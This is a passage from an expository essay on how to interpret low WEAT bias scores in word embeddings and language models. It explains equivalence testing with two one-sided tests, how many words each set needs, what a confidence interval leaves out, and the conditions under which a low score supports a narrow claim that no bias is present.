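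Bento and colleagues report each user's statistic as well as whether it is significant after correction. This is good practice because correction makes some significant results non-significant without changing the associations. They call the statistic "raw", but it has already been divided by the standard deviation, so it doesn't show the size of the difference in cosine similarity.

They also report three checks that would help interpret a low WEAT score. The first is the number of attribute words that remained after tokenization. The second is the cosine between the average A vector and the average B vector. If this cosine is close to 1 and the averages are about equally long, their difference g is short, and every word score will be small whatever the target words are. The third is a flag for cases where the standard deviation is zero.

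### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* and the whitening study both report the effect size d with a permutation p-value. The first uses a two-sided test, which can also detect a strong association in the unexpected direction. These numbers are much more useful for finding a bias than for arguing that there is none.

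Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. BERT's effect size of 0.48 on the science and arts test (p = 0.17) could be misread this way. With eight words per set, a rough 90 per cent interval runs from −0.4 to 1.3, which includes both zero and large effects.

*Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. But a researcher who first decides how large a difference would matter can show that the actual difference is smaller. In the article's example, patients rate their back pain on a 100-millimetre scale and say they feel slightly better when the rating improves by 9 millimetres. A treatment whose effect is clearly below 9 millimetres is therefore of little use to them.

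Lakens describes a procedure called two one-sided tests, or TOST. For WEAT, it would work as follows:

1. Before computing any scores, the analyst fixes δ, the smallest gap that would matter.
2. One test checks whether the gap is significantly above −δ, and another whether it is significantly below δ.
3. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the analyst can claim that the gap is smaller than δ in either direction.

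This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −δ and δ. The level is 90 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail.

Suppose δ is 0.03, the observed gap is 0.005 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.05. With 25 words per set, the standard error of the gap is 0.05 × √(2/25), or 0.014. The interval is 0.005 ± 1.645 × 0.014, or −0.018 to 0.028, which lies within ±0.03 and so supports the claim. With eight words per set, the same gap and standard deviation give an interval from −0.036 to 0.046, which extends beyond ±0.03 and so does not support the claim.

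In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) says equivalence tests are still rare in research on language models, and uses one to study a different kind of bias. Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two documents with conflicting recommendations, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and measured how strongly the model favoured whichever it read first. The study used 13 pairs of words and ten ways of presenting the documents. Fitch set the limit for a trivial effect at 0.15 nats, which multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1.16.

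The preference for the first document was statistically significant in all ten conditions. In eight, the whole 90 per cent interval was beyond the limit, so the effect was larger than trivial. In the other two, the interval crossed the limit (one ran from −0.262 to −0.082 nats), so the effect might or might not have been trivial. The equivalence test failed in all ten conditions, so Fitch could not call any of the effects trivial. Fitch could tell the clear effects from the unresolved ones only by comparing the intervals with the limit.

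A researcher can also estimate how many words such a test needs. When d is near zero, its standard error is roughly 2/√(2m − 1), the standard deviation of random groupings with m words per set. If the observed d is exactly 0, the 90 per cent interval excludes an effect of size D in both directions when

1.645 × 2/√(2m − 1) < D

| Effect to rule out | Words needed in each set if d = 0 |
| --- | --- |
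| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 136 |

Only three of the ten tests from 2017 have sets of at least 23 words each. Five have six or eight words per set, too few to rule out even a "large" effect of 0.8.

The table also describes the best case. With 23 words per set, d must fall within about 0.01 of zero to exclude 0.5, and chance alone would usually push it further from zero than that. A researcher needs about 70 words per set to have an 80 per cent chance of excluding 0.5 when there is no true difference.

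It is better to limit the gap than d, because a limit of 0.5 on d permits a wider gap when the words' association scores vary more. Choosing the limit, δ, is difficult because there is no equivalent of the patients who can say when they feel better. Researchers could build systems on embeddings with different gaps and find the gap at which unequal treatment becomes noticeable. But in Katô and Miyao's coreference experiment, the systems still treated the genders unequally when d was close to zero, so there may be no gap small enough to guarantee equal treatment. Researchers could also divide neutral control words at random many times and use the typical gap as δ. That would show whether the target groups differ more than arbitrary groups do, but not whether the difference is harmful.

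### What the interval leaves out

These calculations treat the target words as a random sample from a larger population, such as all occupations. In practice, analysts pick typical words or take them from an earlier study. The interval accounts for random sampling variation but not for how the analyst chose the words, so another analyst's list could give a gap well outside it. A random sample from a published list of occupations would fit the calculations better. If the test covers every word of interest, there is no larger population to sample from, so the gap has no sampling error.

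The attribute words are also a selection, but the interval is calculated as if they were fixed. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT creates false confidence because it averages over the attribute words before measuring variation. They simulated an unbiased embedding with eight words in each target and attribute set, drawing all the cosines from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. They report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 simulated samples were at least as extreme as one they had picked out, which had an effect size of 1.27.

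That percentage can't be right for the standard effect size. With eight words per set and no real difference, d should be that far from zero only about 1 per cent of the time. The low p-values that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report for the same sample also imply that a value that far from zero is unusual.

But they are right that the averaging matters, and it can make d too low as well as too high. Their simulation uses eight words in each attribute set, so the noise in each word score has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 0.04. With two words in each set, it would be 0.08. If the true gap were 0.04, d would be about 0.89 with eight words per set but only 0.49 with two. In real embeddings, a word's cosines with similar attribute words are not independent, so these two values of d would be closer together. Short attribute lists can still add enough noise to hide an association.

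Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model as an alternative. It uses the individual cosine distances to estimate each target word's average distance from the stereotypes associated with its group, from other groups' stereotypes and from the two kinds of control words. It assumes that the averages for different words come from a common distribution, so the estimates for words with little data also draw on data from the other words. The model produces a range of plausible values for each word and for the whole list.

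When they applied the model to published word lists for religion, gender and race, the ranges were fairly wide. They concluded that lists of the usual length rarely give strong reasons to claim a systematic bias. Ranges this wide also give no strong reason to claim that there is no bias.

An interval based on one set of vectors also doesn't account for variation between training runs, sentence contexts and ways of processing the vectors. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test under several reasonable choices and check whether the interval stays within the limits each time. If it does only for one choice of attribute words, the finding applies only to those words.

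### Conditions for trusting a low score

The standard test cannot prove that a stereotype is absent, as Schröder and colleagues point out. With an equivalence test and the checks above, a low score can support a narrower negative claim under these conditions:

- The analyst chose the groups before seeing the scores, and they match the stereotype in question. A test of science and arts words says little about a stereotype that separates nurses from engineers.
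- The method detects a known association in the same model with the same attribute words. For pleasant and unpleasant words, this could be the flowers and insects test. For male and female terms, it could be a comparison of words such as "king" and "queen", if they are not already in the attribute sets.
- The 90 per cent interval for the gap lies within limits set in advance.
- The result holds with other suitable attribute words, after whitening and, in models such as BERT, across different sentences.

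The analyst can then claim that, in this model, these two groups of words differ by less than δ in their average lean between these two sets of attributes. The analyst can add that the words share no notable lean and that no stereotype cuts across the groups only if the mean score, the standard deviation and the largest absolute score are also close to those of neutral control words.
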